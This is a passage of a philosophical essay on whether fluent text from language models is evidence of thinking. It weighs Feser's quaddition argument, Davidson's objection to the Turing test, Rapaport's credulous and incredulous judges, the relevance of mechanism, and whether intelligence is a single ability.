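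People can often recognise something before they can define it, so evidence of thinking can be useful without a definition. But a strict answer to the metaphysical question could make all the behavioural evidence irrelevant. In a 2013 paper on Saul Kripke and James Ross, Feser defended an argument about "quaddition", an invented operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. A calculator that has only ever handled numbers below 57 fits both addition and quaddition. Testing it further only moves the problem to larger numbers, and Feser argues that nothing physical about the machine settles which operation it performs. He says that a person who adds is definitely adding, and concludes that thought cannot be a purely physical process.

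If Feser is right, the odds that a computer thinks are zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. The natural reply is that a person's brain and past sums also fit both operations, so Feser needs another reason to believe that human thought is so definite. His argument is also about what adding is, not whether the machine will get the next total right, so it leaves open whether fluent text is a good guide to a machine's ability to solve problems.

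Donald Davidson raised a different problem with the test in a 1990 essay, *Turing's Test*. He thought we work out what a stranger's words mean by seeing what the stranger responds to. If someone says an unfamiliar word whenever a rabbit runs past, we have some reason to think it means "rabbit". The judge in Turing's game sees only typed words and assumes that "rabbit" means to the machine what it means to the judge. Davidson concluded that the judge cannot tell from the text alone whether the machine means anything by its words.

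Davidson thought that Turing allowed the judge too little outward evidence, because the judge cannot see how the machine deals with the objects it talks about. His objection is easier to test than Searle's because it does not require looking inside the machine. Researchers can give a machine a camera and check whether it applies its words to the right things.

A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) describes a test in which the economist Gary Smith asked several models to draw a possum with its body parts labelled. They drew the animal well but put the labels almost anywhere, so that "ear" might point to a foot. Another contributor, who works on computer vision, replied that developers had built the language and image systems separately and joined them later, and expected the fault to disappear within one to three years. A model can write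 a fluent paragraph about possums' ears even if it mislabels them in a drawing. Correct labels would provide some of the evidence Davidson wanted.

Chen and colleagues answer this kind of worry by arguing that language already contains a great deal of knowledge about reality, which models can extract and use outside language. Their example of a model suggesting laboratory experiments supports this, because an experiment may fail if the model has misunderstood the materials. Davidson's objection is therefore strongest when a judge only chats with the model, and weaker when something outside the conversation can show that what the model said was wrong.

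### Credulous and incredulous judges

Rapaport tries to sort these positions by separating three questions that people often treat as one: whether language models have passed a Turing test, whether they did so in the right way, and whether they are intelligent. Cappelen and Dever think the models talk like us and are intelligent. Searle's followers can accept that the models pass but deny that they understand. Other critics think no model has yet passed a serious test.

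Rapaport attributes much of the disagreement to differences between judges. He calls those who merely chat "credulous" and those who probe for weaknesses "incredulous". An incredulous judge looks for abilities such as revising beliefs, making one's own plans and caring whether a statement is true. Rapaport lists eighteen requirements and thinks current models lack many of them, though he admits the list may soon be out of date. An incredulous judge asks questions that a non-thinker is less likely to answer well, so a good answer is stronger evidence of thinking.

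He compares the verdict to the result of a television cooking contest, where the winner has pleased particular judges and the result may reflect their tastes as much as the food. He thinks Turing was right to care less about what intelligence "really is" than about whether we consider a machine intelligent, because people will rely on machines they consider intelligent.

One of his own examples shows why the judges' opinion cannot settle the question by itself. When he asked Google about the actor David Alan Grier, its AI summary merged two people with that name into one man who was an actor, a comedian and a professor of technology policy. A credulous reader would have accepted the summary even though it was wrong.

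### Does learning from human writing weaken the evidence?

All sides can agree that language models learned to write from people, but they disagree about how much credit the models deserve for what they write. One contributor to Leiter Reports gives all the credit to the people who wrote the text the models learned from, and none to the software that combines their work. Gilestro replies that humans also learn from others, and that nobody thinks less of a mathematician for having gone to school.

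Sceptics often say that models can interpolate, filling in gaps between examples they have seen, but cannot extrapolate beyond them. This distinction is clear when there is only one thing to measure, but it works less neatly for text, which has far too many features. A model trained on houses of 50 to 200 square metres interpolates the price of a 100-square-metre house and extrapolates that of a 500-square-metre one. But if a new passage of text had a 90% chance of falling within the familiar range on each of 100 independent features, the chance of it doing so on all of them would be only about 1 in 38,000. As another contributor to Leiter Reports points out, almost everything new would count as extrapolation, so the word no longer separates copying from reasoning.

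Brian Leiter, who runs the blog and teaches law, offers a more useful test. He reports that legal scholars have found language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because judges often have reasons they leave out of their written decisions, and the models learn only from what judges write. If he is right, models that learn from text should be weak on questions whose real answers people seldom write down, and researchers can test them on such questions.

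On the other side, Gilestro imagines finding a language model inside an alien probe, with its behaviour and internal workings unchanged. He suspects that many people would be readier to call it intelligent than they are now. This need not be prejudice, because people who know that engineers trained the model on human writing have a reason to expect fluent text from it even if it doesn't think. People who don't know where it came from lack that reason.

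Knowing that a model was trained on human writing should weaken some of its outputs as evidence of thinking more than others. A model trained on millions of condolence letters would probably write a good one whether or not it could reason. Training on human writing does much less to explain a correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved.

### Does the mechanism matter?

In *AI and the human mind*, another reply to Chen and colleagues in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that they treat both minds and models as black boxes when only the mind is one. On this view, we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do. We do have another explanation of what language models do, because engineers built them to predict tokens. Vannacci concludes that showing intelligence in a machine would require evidence that its known mechanism cannot fully account for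 its behaviour.

No machine could meet a standard that requires behavior its mechanism can't explain, because everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. By the same standard, people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every word they say in terms of neurons, even though they would be as intelligent as before.

Cappelen and Dever call a cruder version of this argument the "just an X" fallacy. A van Gogh is pigment in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* pigment in oil. They pose a dilemma for critics who say that prediction explains everything a model does. If "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic has explained how the model understands, not shown that it doesn't. If "everything" excludes understanding, the critic has assumed the conclusion.

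We also can't infer much about what a network learned to do from the fact that engineers trained it to predict. Gilestro cites an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They then trained a second, small network that could work out where the pieces were from the first network's internal values, even though the first network had never been shown a board. It was accurate to say that the first network predicted the next move, but that description left out how it made its predictions.

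Vannacci's claim is stronger if it concerns fluency alone. Training on fluent text is enough to explain why a model produces fluent text, so fluency gives little further reason to believe the model has a mind. The training explains much less completely how a model reaches the right answer to a new problem.

The remaining disagreement is over whether evidence about how a system works can outweigh evidence about how well it performs. Rapaport thinks the inner workings matter only if they fail to produce the right output. Maudlin thinks output alone is never enough, because a lookup table could produce it. He also says language models *prove* that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes the models are unintelligent, which is what he was supposed to show. Gilestro would count both kinds of evidence. Finding an algorithm for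 addition inside a model would strengthen the case that the model can add, while finding a list of memorised sums would weaken it. His position is the most sensible of the three, because he does not decide in advance which kind of evidence should count for more.

### Is intelligence one thing?

The philosopher P. D. Magnus, in *Turing cycles*, thinks that Chen and colleagues' main mistake was to ask whether AI has human-level intelligence. He argues that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities" that are only loosely related, and that the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people mistake such a collection for a single thing. He thinks AI has human-level intelligence in one sense but not in another.

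A contributor to Leiter Reports defends the concept of intelligence by pointing to the success of research on human intelligence. Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern supports everyday judgements about people. For example, a stranger who explains a tax rule clearly can probably also read a map.

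The same pattern need not hold in machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* explains that Susan Schneider uses the term "savant" for AI systems that are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. GPT-3 was uneven in this way. It wrote convincing news articles but multiplied poorly, a combination that would be astonishing in a person.

Chen and colleagues note that children, ordinary adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, in different amounts and with different strengths. They ask only that machines have the core abilities at comparable levels, but it is difficult to decide which abilities are core. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that they start from a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", then call it human-centred bias to require control of a body. He thinks they have changed their standard,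 because controlling a body takes a good deal of cognition.

If Magnus is right, thinking is not a single thing, so fluency has a different likelihood ratio for each ability. A long, coherent story is strong evidence that a model can keep track of characters, because a model that couldn't would soon contradict itself. The same story is hardly any evidence that the model can multiply 46 by 83, and asking it to multiply is a better test of that.
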